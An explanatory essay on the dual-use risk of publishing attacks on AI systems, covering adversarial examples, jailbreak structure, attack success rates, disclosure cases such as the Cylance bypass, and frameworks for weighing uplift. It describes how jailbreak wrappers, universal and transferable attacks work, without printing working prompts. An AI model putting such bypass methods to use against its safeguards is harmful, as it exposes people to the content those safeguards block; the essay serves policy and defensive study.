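# Publishing adversarial examples and attack methods: dual-use risk, persistence and disclosure

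## What is published when an attack on an AI system is published

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered or built to make a machine-learning system give a wrong or forbidden output. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made one from a photograph of the university's Healy Hall. A common image classifier labelled the original "castle" with 85.8% confidence. Lohn then ran a program that made a series of small changes to the picture, hard for a person to notice, and the classifier labelled the result "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence. The program used openly published techniques and free computing time. Researchers had published those techniques so that others could study the weakness, but anyone who wants to exploit it can also use them.

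The best-known adversarial examples for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are *jailbreaks*. Developers train these models to decline certain requests and often add filters around them. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what those safeguards are meant to block. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the word only for attacks by the person using the system. It uses "indirect prompt injection" for instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or document for the model to read.

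A jailbreak usually consists of a *payload*, which is the harmful request itself, and a wrapper that gets it past the safeguards. It also helps to distinguish the product of an attack from the means of making it. The altered photograph of Healy Hall is a *working input*, the exact file that succeeds. The program that altered it is an *attack method*, and it can do the same to other photographs.

### Why small changes can flip a decision

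*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard formal definition of an adversarial example for a classifier. Let f be the classifier, x an ordinary input and y its correct label. An altered input x′ is an adversarial example if the distance between x′ and x is small and f(x′) differs from y. In a targeted attack, f(x′) must also equal a particular wrong label, such as "triceratops".

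A linear classifier is the simplest system for which such inputs exist. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and decides by the sign of the total. Suppose the inputs are the brightness values of 1,000 pixels, each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and a certain image scores +2. An attacker lowers the brightness of each pixel by 0.05 where its weight is positive and raises it by 0.05 where its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 5, from +2 to −3, which flips the decision.

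In general, the score falls by the step size times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs. The number of inputs matters most. The same step would lower the score by only 0.05 with ten inputs but by 500 with 100,000, and the largest change to any pixel would still be 0.05.

The attacker also has to change each input in the right direction. If each input moved up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.16, far too little to matter. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a classifier of handwritten digits was still right about half the time under random noise that made the digits hardly readable to a person, but tailored changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

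Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the linear account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and used it to build a fast attack on neural networks. On a simple linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given input. That proposal has not held up well in direct testing. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were clearly non-linear even very close to an input, and more so in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The arithmetic above therefore fully explains why linear classifiers are vulnerable, but it only partly explains why deep networks are, by showing how many tiny changes can add up.

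Text can't be changed by an amount as small as 0.05, because a language model takes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an attacker can only swap one token for another. The attacker can still search for an input by trying many wordings, keeping those that bring the model closer to the forbidden answer, and repeating. A program can run that search, a person can do it by hand, or one language model can propose wordings while another judges the replies. The change usually doesn't need to be invisible, since the attacker is the person typing the input.

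### Access, transfer and universality

In the linear example the attacker had to know the sign of every weight. Researchers call this *white-box* access, meaning full knowledge of the system, including its parameters. With *black-box* access the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of a chatbot can. *Gray-box* access covers the cases in between. The maker of an *open-weight* model has released its parameters, so anyone who downloads them can attack the model much as in the white-box case.

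Black-box attackers usually know more about their target than the name suggests. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that these attackers know what task the system performs, and therefore roughly what data its makers trained it on. They can gather similar data, train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its internals, and then try the resulting attack on the real target.

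This works only if attacks *transfer*, meaning that an input made on one system also succeeds on another. They often do, but the rate varies. When Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial images of digits for one classifier and fed them to others, the others misclassified between 2% and 87.1% of them, depending on the pair. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites later findings that successful perturbations are similar across related architectures, which would help explain the variation. For language models, NIST concludes that attackers can feasibly use open-weight models to develop attacks on closed ones.

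*Universality* is the range of inputs or requests that a single attack covers. The attacks described so far need a new search for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding one faint pattern to almost any natural photograph makes a classifier mislabel it with high probability. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. If it also transfers, a person can copy and use it without the skill to adapt it or access to the target's internals.

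### What an attack success rate measures

The usual headline figure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted.

AI systems also fail when nobody attacks them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) put 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then using known jailbreaks. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the jailbroken ones, so the attacks added 7.57 percentage points, less than half of the rate for jailbroken requests. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked. They may have recognised the jailbreak or failed to understand the disguised request, but the benchmark cannot yet distinguish between these explanations.

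Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Some count any response that isn't a refusal, while others require an answer that serves the harmful purpose, so two papers can report very different rates for the same attack. Automated judges add further errors. When checked against human labels, the judge that Maple and colleagues used passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. A judge with that second error rate would report at least 37.9% for a model that never misbehaved, about twice the rate the benchmark found under attack. False alarms must therefore have been much rarer in the main run than in the labelled set, but how much rarer is unknown. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise.

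A low success rate can mislead too, because an attacker may need only one success. If attempts were independent, an attack that works 2% of the time would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Partly for this reason, some testers now report how much it costs to jailbreak a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In its July 2026 test of four leading models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

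### From spam filters to chatbots

Many accounts begin in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for altered images that deep networks misclassify. Biggio and Roli dispute that starting date. By 2004 researchers had already shown that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter while keeping the message readable, and NIST traces early work back to 1988. Attacks grew in scale after 2013. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced an attack that made adversarial images quick to generate, and others developed physical attacks, including printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition and markings that misled road-sign classifiers. Defences appeared quickly and mostly failed. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues got round all thirteen of the defences they examined. Leading conferences had accepted these defences, and their developers had tested nearly all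 of them against tailored attacks.

At first, people wrote chatbot jailbreaks by hand. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search on small open-weight models and found that the results transferred to commercial systems, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. They shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and then released their code. Those models are no longer current, but attacks still transfer this way. In September 2026, a CyberScoop security podcast episode, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, described jailbreaks that researchers had found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to frontier systems.

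### The layers of a publication

The phrase "publishing an attack" is too imprecise to argue about because attack studies differ in what they release. Zou and colleagues released the code for theirs, while Maple and colleagues withheld their code. A publication can contain up to six layers, and each helps both attackers and defenders.

| Layer | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
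| Bare fact of a weakness | A reason to test, to delay a launch or to keep a person in charge of the decision | Knowledge that a search is likely to pay off |
| Aggregate success rates | A way to compare systems and to follow repairs over time | A hint about which system is the softest target |
| Class of attack | A family of failures to repair, beyond any single input | A short list of approaches to try first |
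| Full description of the method | An account of why the system failed, and the means to build a test | Everything except the programming and tuning |
| Code | Cheap tests that anyone can repeat on later versions | A tool that runs without the expertise needed to build it |
| Working inputs | Proof of the claim, and an exact case to reproduce and block | Something to copy and use at once |

The upper rows are mostly harmless, but they do carry information. Maple and colleagues report that role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format 32.8%, while encoding tricks and the other reported classes drew them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Developers and attackers can both use these figures to find where safety training is weak. Partly for this reason, Maple and colleagues pool the figures across all eight models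 and do not report how any one model fared against a given class of attack or on a given type of harm. The judge's errors are also too large to support such fine detail. For weapons capable of mass harm, though, they expect pooled results to remain the most detailed they ever release.

The description of the method is the hardest layer to classify, because it can help both defenders and attackers. Tramèr and colleagues complained that earlier papers had shown only the final, successful attack and omitted how it was found and which attempts had failed. Designers of new defences then reused old attacks as tests without adapting them, which gave them false confidence. Tramèr and colleagues therefore wrote out their whole reasoning for each of the thirteen defences they attacked. No single attack would have beaten them all, so a collection of finished attacks would have taught the designers of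 the next defence little. The reasoning is also what a capable attacker would most want to learn. In this case the choice to publish it was fairly easy, because the targets were research defences and not products with millions of users. Tramèr and colleagues told the designers beforehand and released all their code.

Code mainly changes who can attack. Biggio and Roli give the example of phishing kits, ready-made tools that break into legitimate websites and hide fraudulent pages there. These kits let people with no particular skill run large-scale attacks. Code saves a specialist days or weeks of work, but a beginner may have no attack without it. How the items in the table rank by danger therefore depends on the attacker's skill. An expert may learn more from a good description than from a hundred working inputs, while a beginner can do nothing with the description.

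Publishing working inputs can also create a problem for defenders. Once test prompts are public, developers can train a model to refuse those exact prompts, which raises its score without making it harder to attack in other ways. Maple and colleagues give this as a second reason for withholding their prompts, besides misuse. Withholding prompts makes it harder for outsiders to check the results, which is why other benchmarks release theirs in full. MLCommons, the consortium behind Maple and colleagues' benchmark, tries to reduce this problem by keeping the complete records available to authorised auditors and trusted researchers. It publishes the classification of attacks, the scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates. Release policies, which a later section compares, are largely choices about what to publish and what to restrict. Researchers disagree about whether a demonstration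 can convince readers without also giving them the means to carry out the attack.

The distinction between publishing an example, a method and code is less clear for universal jailbreaks. An altered photograph is one working input with one effect. A universal jailbreak is also a single piece of text, short enough to print as an illustration, but readers can make a new attack each time by replacing the request in it. Printing one example therefore gives them most of what the method and the code would.

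## Why a working demonstration is hard to separate from an attack

A thing is *dual-use* if people can use it for both legitimate and illegitimate ends. The term traditionally referred to technology with both civilian and military applications. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that this is too narrow for language technology, because civilian criminals can now get the same tools as everyone else. *Misuse* is the act of using a thing against its intended purpose. Remote-desktop software is dual-use from the day it goes on sale, but misuse begins only when an intruder uses it to stay inside a victim's network. *Accidental harm* requires no bad intent. For example, researchers who scan a country's networks for weaknesses may disrupt the systems they are trying to protect.

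Researchers can prevent much accidental harm by designing tests carefully, but misuse is harder to prevent because it depends on what other people do later. Of the 80 security papers that Lent and colleagues reviewed, 37% mentioned possible misuse, and none discussed dual use.

The case that a demonstration can't be separated from an attack has three premises:

1. Showing that a system can be fooled takes an input that fools it.
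2. That input is the same object an attacker would use.
3. Nothing in the input marks the purpose of the person using it.

If all of these are true, anyone who publishes the proof also publishes the means of attack. The argument is strong when the proof has to convince the general public, but weaker when a few people can check it in private.

### Proving a failure without showing the input

A claim that a system is robust covers every input an attacker might try, so a single counterexample refutes it. Researchers can sometimes prove that a counterexample exists without finding it. For the 1,000-pixel linear classifier, the sizes of the weights add up to 100, which is enough to show that a change of 0.05 per pixel can flip the decision. Publishing only that sum doesn't reveal which pixels to brighten and which to darken. Deep networks have no comparably simple sum, so researchers usually have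 to prove the weakness by finding an adversarial example.

Researchers can find a working input without publishing it, however, and report only aggregate results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* does this for chatbots, and *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) does it for AI agents that attack software. The second study withheld its private targets, its exploit instructions and the raw records of what the agents did, and it acknowledges that this limits others' ability to rerun the experiments. Aggregate results still give attackers a few hints, and readers cannot check whether the reported successes were real or whether the selection was fair.

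Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company reported 89% agreement between the model's severity ratings and those of outside contractors. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie replied that the public still didn't know how often the model had flagged sound code, and called the published successes a "highlight reel".

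Researchers can also publish a *cryptographic hash* of the input, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Anyone who has the file can compute the same fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint or find another file that matches it. If a researcher publishes the fingerprint now and the input next year, readers can confirm that it is the same input.

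Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of the software flaws its models find, which had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Each entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the software's maintainers. Anthropic then adds the severity rating, and it adds the project's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

A hash proves that Anthropic possesses a finding, but not that the flaw is real. Anthropic therefore relies on outside security firms to reproduce the findings. They had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This partly answers Schneier and Lie, but the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic prioritises the more severe ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Readers must also partly trust Anthropic on the dates, which come from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash.

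Hashes would work less well for jailbreaks. The developer may have changed the model by the time a researcher publishes the text, in which case readers could confirm what the text was but not that it had ever worked. The hash reveals almost nothing if the hidden text is long and unpredictable. If the text is short, an attacker could hash likely guesses until one matches, so a careful researcher adds random characters before computing the hash.

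In principle, a researcher could use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that they have an image that fools a particular open-weight model, without revealing anything else about the image. The proof requires a test of success that a program can run, and it takes a lot of computation for large models. A program can check whether a label is wrong, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether an answer would really help a criminal. An outsider testing a commercial chatbot also lacks the model parameters needed to construct the proof.

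The remaining option is to show the input in confidence to someone readers trust. Tramèr and colleagues offered their adversarial examples to the designers of all thirteen defences they had broken, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed that the evaluations were accurate. This is unusually good evidence because the designers had good reason to look for mistakes. A member organisation of MLCommons has similarly reviewed the attack code that Maple and colleagues withheld from the public. That review is useful, but it is less independent than confirmation from the designers of a broken defence.

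Under confidential checking, the public still has to accept someone else's judgement. Defenders who aren't on the list hear that a weakness exists but can't test their own systems for it, and each reviewer's copy could leak. Schneier and Lie accept that some material should stay restricted, and call for independent audits, compulsory publication of aggregate performance figures and funded access for academic researchers. These measures would reduce what readers have to take on trust but wouldn't eliminate it.

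### Harmless payloads and practice targets

When software researchers find a flaw that lets an outsider run programs on someone's computer, they often prove it by making the computer open its calculator. This is harmless, and it shows that the outsider could have run something else. But the demonstration includes all the code that exploits the flaw, so an attacker only has to replace the command that opens the calculator with one that installs ransomware.

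A researcher can do much the same with a jailbreak by putting a mild request, such as one for an insult, into the wrapper. Readers then see no dangerous content, but they still get a wrapper they can reuse. Maple and colleagues treat the type of attack and the type of harm as independent, because one attack mechanism can serve every kind of harmful request.

A harmless demonstration also proves less about a chatbot than about a computer. A computer that will run any program an outsider chooses can run ransomware as well as a calculator, but a language model processes the request together with the attack text around it and may refuse a more dangerous request. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, the effect of the attacks varied with the type of harm. Unsafe answers rose most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and a successful attack that produced insults would have been poor evidence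 about either. A researcher who publishes only a harmless example may therefore reveal the part of the attack that others can reuse without proving that it works for the most dangerous requests.

Researchers can also attack a system that nobody depends on. Many of the papers in Lent and colleagues' review used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, or older public models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. This protects users during the experiment, but it doesn't show that a current product has the same weakness. Lent and colleagues also note that BERT is still in heavy circulation, so an older model isn't always one that nobody depends on.

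The security company Endgame, now part of Elastic, released a tool that alters malicious programs until a machine-learning detector accepts them. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* explains that the researchers aimed the tool at a "likeness" of commercial antivirus products, not a replica. They described the best defence they knew of alongside the attack, and argued that criminals had much cheaper ways to evade detection. They may well have been right that the tool added little to what criminals could already do, but it was still the same kind of tool an attacker would build. They concede that another of their releases, an openly available malware detector, "certainly can aid an attacker".

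Demonstrating an attack on a research defence mostly exposes the method. Tramèr and colleagues attacked only research defences, so their finished adversarial examples threatened almost nobody. They still acknowledged that someone could use their method against a system in use, then or later, and called this risk unavoidable. The premise that the proof and the attack are the same object is therefore too strong for the adversarial examples, since an image that fools one abandoned classifier may be useless elsewhere. It is closer to the truth for the method, which can be run again on a new target.

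### What an input reveals about its user

Some inputs look far from innocent, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon or a file that contains live ransomware. This is the obvious objection to the remaining premise, but such content shows how much harm could follow and reveals much less about why someone is using it. Testing whether a chatbot refuses to help with weapons requires asking it for that help, and testing an antivirus product requires malware.

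Researchers often try to separate a demonstration from an attack by stating how their code should be used. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents an efficient attack on image classifiers and relies on a "responsible usage license" to limit misuse of the code. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) says its code is intended only for defensive research but releases it under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that permits almost any use.

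Such labels have some effect. A company with lawyers will hesitate to break a licence, and a student may learn from the documentation that testing someone else's product requires permission. But the code runs whether or not the user has read either, and download terms are unlikely to deter someone planning fraud.

### Two attacks on products in use

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, showed in *Cylance, I Kill You!* how to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used machine learning to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. The product scored each file from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). The researchers studied how their copy of the software calculated the score and found that it gave great weight to text inside a program and strongly favoured text from one online game. When they added text from the game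 to Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, its score rose from −852 to +999, and the tool still worked as before.

Skylight Cyber reported that its bypass worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384 malicious files. Cylance measured a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that helps coordinate the reporting of software flaws. The centre judged that the difference did not matter to the risk, because an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

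The researchers published their reasoning, results and a demonstration on July 18, but withheld the name of the game and the list of text strings. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reported that they withheld the name so that Cylance could fix the problem before hackers exploited it. But they had gone to the press before contacting Cylance, so the company had no head start over anyone who could reconstruct the attack from the description.

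BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, confirmed the flaw within three days but disputed that the bypass was universal, saying it defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. It added anti-tampering controls, trained the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It had already fixed the scoring on its own servers and promised an update for customers' computers within days.

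On September 6, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that SE Labs, an outside firm the company had asked to test the fix, had found that the latest version of CylancePROTECT stopped every altered sample. The next day, Skylight Cyber released the name of the game and the list of strings at a conference. It said that the attack still worked against the home edition, a separate product, and that it had been unable to verify the fix to the business edition. Both accounts could be true, since SE Labs had tested only the business edition.

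Withholding the strings for seven weeks probably did more to stop unskilled attackers than skilled ones. A capable reader with a copy of the product could have followed the published reasoning, and Skylight Cyber later said that many other games worked just as well. Publishing the strings made the attack available to people who couldn't do that analysis. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop those strings, but warned that the same method would probably expose weaknesses in other security products that used machine learning.

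The case also supports the premise about purpose. The added text was ordinary text found in every copy of the game. To check the repair, SE Labs altered real malware using Skylight Cyber's techniques and others that attackers might try. It made these files for testing in its laboratory, but emailing them to a hospital would have been an attack.

Will Pearce and Nick Landers developed an attack on Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote numerical scores into the hidden headers of messages. In some configurations, the sender could see these scores when a message bounced. The researchers collected scores, trained a copy of the scoring model on them and used the copy to learn what gave an email a better score. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) made public the code from their conference talk and the scored data. They wrote that the code was "designed to attack" Proofpoint's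 scoring system. That description would look incriminating if a criminal had written it, but they were presenting security research.

The flaw later received an entry, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which security teams use to track what they need to repair. The entry links to both the code and the slides, so the same links that give defenders the evidence they need also lead anyone else directly to the attack.

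Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the vulnerability's severity at 3.7 out of 10, or low. The company said that the affected engine detected only spam, not malware, and that most customers also used a newer engine that wasn't susceptible. It also said that the copied score was an intermediate value that the product didn't use directly to block messages. It advised customers to reject mail for invalid recipients early, so that bounced messages would no longer return scores to senders. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers.

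AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, nevertheless describes the researchers as having bypassed the live system. Some emails may have got through even if the attack wasn't effective against most customers. The researchers published nearly everything, including code and data that let others rebuild the copied model and gave them the means of attack. But this material doesn't establish how often crafted emails would have reached an inbox behind the newer engine, so the attack's practical severity remained in dispute.

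### When the attack protects people

In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) treat the system's operator, rather than the attacker, as the person to worry about. Their main example is facial recognition. Police, employers and landlords usually decide to install these systems, and the people whose faces are scanned often cannot refuse. Adversarial examples can help those people evade the software. A photographer at a protest, for instance, can alter pictures before posting them so that software is less likely to detect the faces but people can still see what happened.

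Albert and colleagues give similar examples for other attacks. *Membership inference*, which reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data, could help someone find out whether a facial recognition company had used their photograph and whether they had grounds to sue. Attacks that extract information from a secret credit-scoring model may be one of the only ways to discover that it relies on race. Closing these weaknesses makes a system more secure but also harder to hold to account.

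Artists use adversarial alterations for a different kind of protection. Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago, makes small changes to a digital artwork so that an image generator trained on it learns a misleading version of the artist's style. Whether or not the protection lasts, artists use it to keep control of their own work, but to the company training the generator, the altered image is corrupted data.

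Albert and colleagues also argue that states can use defences to suppress dissent. In their scenario, protesters wear masks to avoid recognition, and the state adopts software that can identify partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with adversarial patterns, and the state counters with a publicly released toolkit for making models more robust. When the protesters turn to specially printed glasses, the state identifies people by their irises or the way they walk instead. Each improvement makes the system harder to fool, and the protesters end up under more invasive surveillance than they began with.

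This example is hypothetical, and the authors acknowledge that it may seem far-fetched. It doesn't show how often research on robustness has had this effect. A state might also adopt iris scanning or gait recognition because it had become cheap, whatever the protesters wore. But the argument depends only on the modest claim that a defence serves whoever operates the system, which seems right. More reliable face recognition protects a bank's customers from impostors and also helps a government find the people who attended a protest.

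Publishing a method for evading recognition gives protesters a tool, but it also gives the surveillance operator examples to train against. Keeping the method secret may preserve its value for the few people who know it, but it deprives everyone else who needs it. Albert and colleagues recommend that companies refuse to help clients harden systems against people whose rights are at risk, and that they investigate how clients will use their products. They are not optimistic about voluntary commitments, which have done little to stop governments from abusing commercial spyware.

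### What purpose and authorization can decide

If the input alone doesn't show whether its use is an attack, security specialists usually look to the rules of the system. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) adopts a definition of this kind, in which a vulnerability is a set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The same wrong label can therefore be harmless in one system and a security failure in another. An antivirus product has an implicit policy against letting malware through, but a free demonstration that names objects in holiday photographs may have no policy that a wrong answer would violate.

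Authorization, meaning permission from someone entitled to give it, separates a test from an intrusion. SE Labs altered malware at the vendor's request, while a criminal who sent the same files to a Cylance customer would have had no permission. The working norm, as Lent and colleagues describe it, is that researchers should get explicit consent before testing a service that runs on someone else's computers but generally don't need it for software on their own machines, even if the vendor's terms forbid such testing. Skylight Cyber's work on its own copy of CylancePROTECT fits that norm. Testing evasive emails on a filter that protects other people would normally require consent.

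But permission to test doesn't settle whether the use is good. The police authorize the engineer who repairs their camera's software, but not the protester who defeats the camera. Under the catalogue rules that Spring and colleagues quote, if a product's owner considers something a vulnerability, the catalogue must treat it as one. That rule is sensible for getting products repaired, but it gives the people in front of the camera no say in what counts as a vulnerability.

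Purpose can distinguish cases that authorization doesn't, such as a protester and a bank robber wearing the same mask, but it is hard to observe. A court can examine what a person did before and after using an attack, and a company can interview someone who asks for access to restricted material. An AI assistant usually has only the conversation as evidence. A researcher who publishes openly has even less, because the readers are unknown and some will read the work years later. Purpose and authorization can therefore help decide who should receive an attack privately and judge what a particular person did with it. They can't make a public file safe, because the researcher's good intentions and the vendor's permission don't extend to the next person who downloads it.

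## How much a publication adds to what attackers can already do

*Uplift* is what an attacker can do with a publication that the same attacker couldn't do with existing tools and knowledge alone. Estimating it takes more than judging how dangerous the content looks. Instructions for a serious attack add nothing if they have been in textbooks for years. Even a short script can add a great deal if it performs the one step an attacker couldn't manage.

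Uplift also depends on the attacker, since code that only saves an expert some time may give a novice a complete attack. Helping novices mainly increases the number of people who can attack, while helping experts can make the worst attacks more severe, because experts already have the other skills a serious attack requires.

### Weighing attackers' gains against defenders' gains

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a framework for this comparison after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that generates text. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that malicious actors could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed the actual model to prepare.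 A University of Washington team published the code for Grover, a model designed to write fake news, for much the same reasons. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether those arguments hold outside software. Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so a result against publishing is a reason for caution but doesn't by itself rule it out.

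Shevlane and Dafoe begin with *counterfactual possession*, their term for whether attackers would get the knowledge even without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers, or wait for another researcher to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore that last possibility when deciding whether to publish. If each researcher publishes because they expect someone else to do so soon, they all publish and make the prediction true. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They apply the same rule to the claim that a paper adds only a little to an existing literature.

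The other factor on the attackers' side is whether they can use what they read. They have to notice the work and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or further knowledge to act on it. Some defensive research is also easy to use for attacks. For example, a description of how a detector works can help someone evade it.

These factors imply that the people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight helps strong groups that had fallen just short of it. Code helps less skilled people, and trained model weights help those who can't afford the training. Even experts gain from reading about a discovery that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made. Beginners can gain too if the release is a finished tool that takes almost no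 skill to run, and a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy is close to this.

Defenders benefit from a publication only if they didn't already know about the problem and can act on it. A warning about one hidden weakness among many can be valuable, but defenders already know about a technology's single obvious misuse. The benefit then depends on how many more people start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get it to everyone who needs it. For example, a website's operator can fix a flaw for all users at once, but every owner of a faulty lock has to replace it.

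Shevlane and Dafoe then weigh the two sides separately for each version of the release, because publishing a paper without code may have a different net effect from publishing it with code. Higher stakes make the net effect larger, whether it is good or bad.

### Why software security may be a poor guide

Under this framework, disclosing an ordinary software flaw usually looks worthwhile. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they gain little from the disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users.

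Other fields lack some of these conditions. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He wrote that no simple and fully effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys, and fixing the problem would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, though publishing was normal in his own field, computer security. Nuclear engineering differs from software even more. The design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

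Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles these harder cases because it exploits social habits. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it would mean monitoring calls and sometimes flagging real people. Attackers can also train their systems against a detector. When the Grover team filtered the model's articles through its own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect afterwards. Publication also helps large platforms such as Facebook defend themselves less than it seems to, because their own researchers would probably have reached the insight anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse on balance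 in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

Most of their examples concern AI as a weapon against people, and the argument applies only partly to attacks on AI systems. The company that runs a chatbot can change its filters for every user at once, as a website operator can, which favours disclosure. But the case for disclosing software flaws depends heavily on being able to fix them, and blocking one jailbreak rarely removes the weakness behind it. Makers of open-weight models also can't push a fix to copies people have already downloaded.

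### Do attackers already know?

Researchers who publish attacks often say that attackers learn nothing new from their work, and considerable evidence supports this. Lohn's attack used only published techniques, and criminals often have easier options, as Elastic argued about its malware-altering tool. For example, an attacker who can get a password by sending a convincing email has little reason to compute an adversarial example.

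In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) found limited evidence of adversarial attacks outside research and argued that many such threats don't justify the drawbacks of a *robust* model, one that resists adversarial examples. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation.

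Their argument includes a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy a company gives up by making the model robust. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is no less accurate on attacks than on other inputs. The ordinary model's error rate is (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, which simplifies to 1 − A + Ap. The robust model's error rate is 1 − A + z. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worth having only when z is less than Ap. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, Ap is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate, before counting the extra cost of training it.

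The result is sensitive to its assumptions, as Raff and colleagues recognise. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster may move the money to a country that won't return it. If an error under attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the company in the example could give up about 8.7 points of accuracy and still break even. The share of attacks matters as much. If a free, easy-to-use tool raised it from 1% to 10%, the break-even loss of accuracy would rise from 0.95 to 9.5 points, even if both kinds of error cost the same.

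That second change is the main difficulty with using the calculation to defend publication. Raff and colleagues treat the rate of attack as a given, which is correct for a company choosing a model, but the rate depends partly on whether researchers release code. A low rate today could mean that adversarial examples are useless to criminals, or that nobody has yet made them convenient to use.

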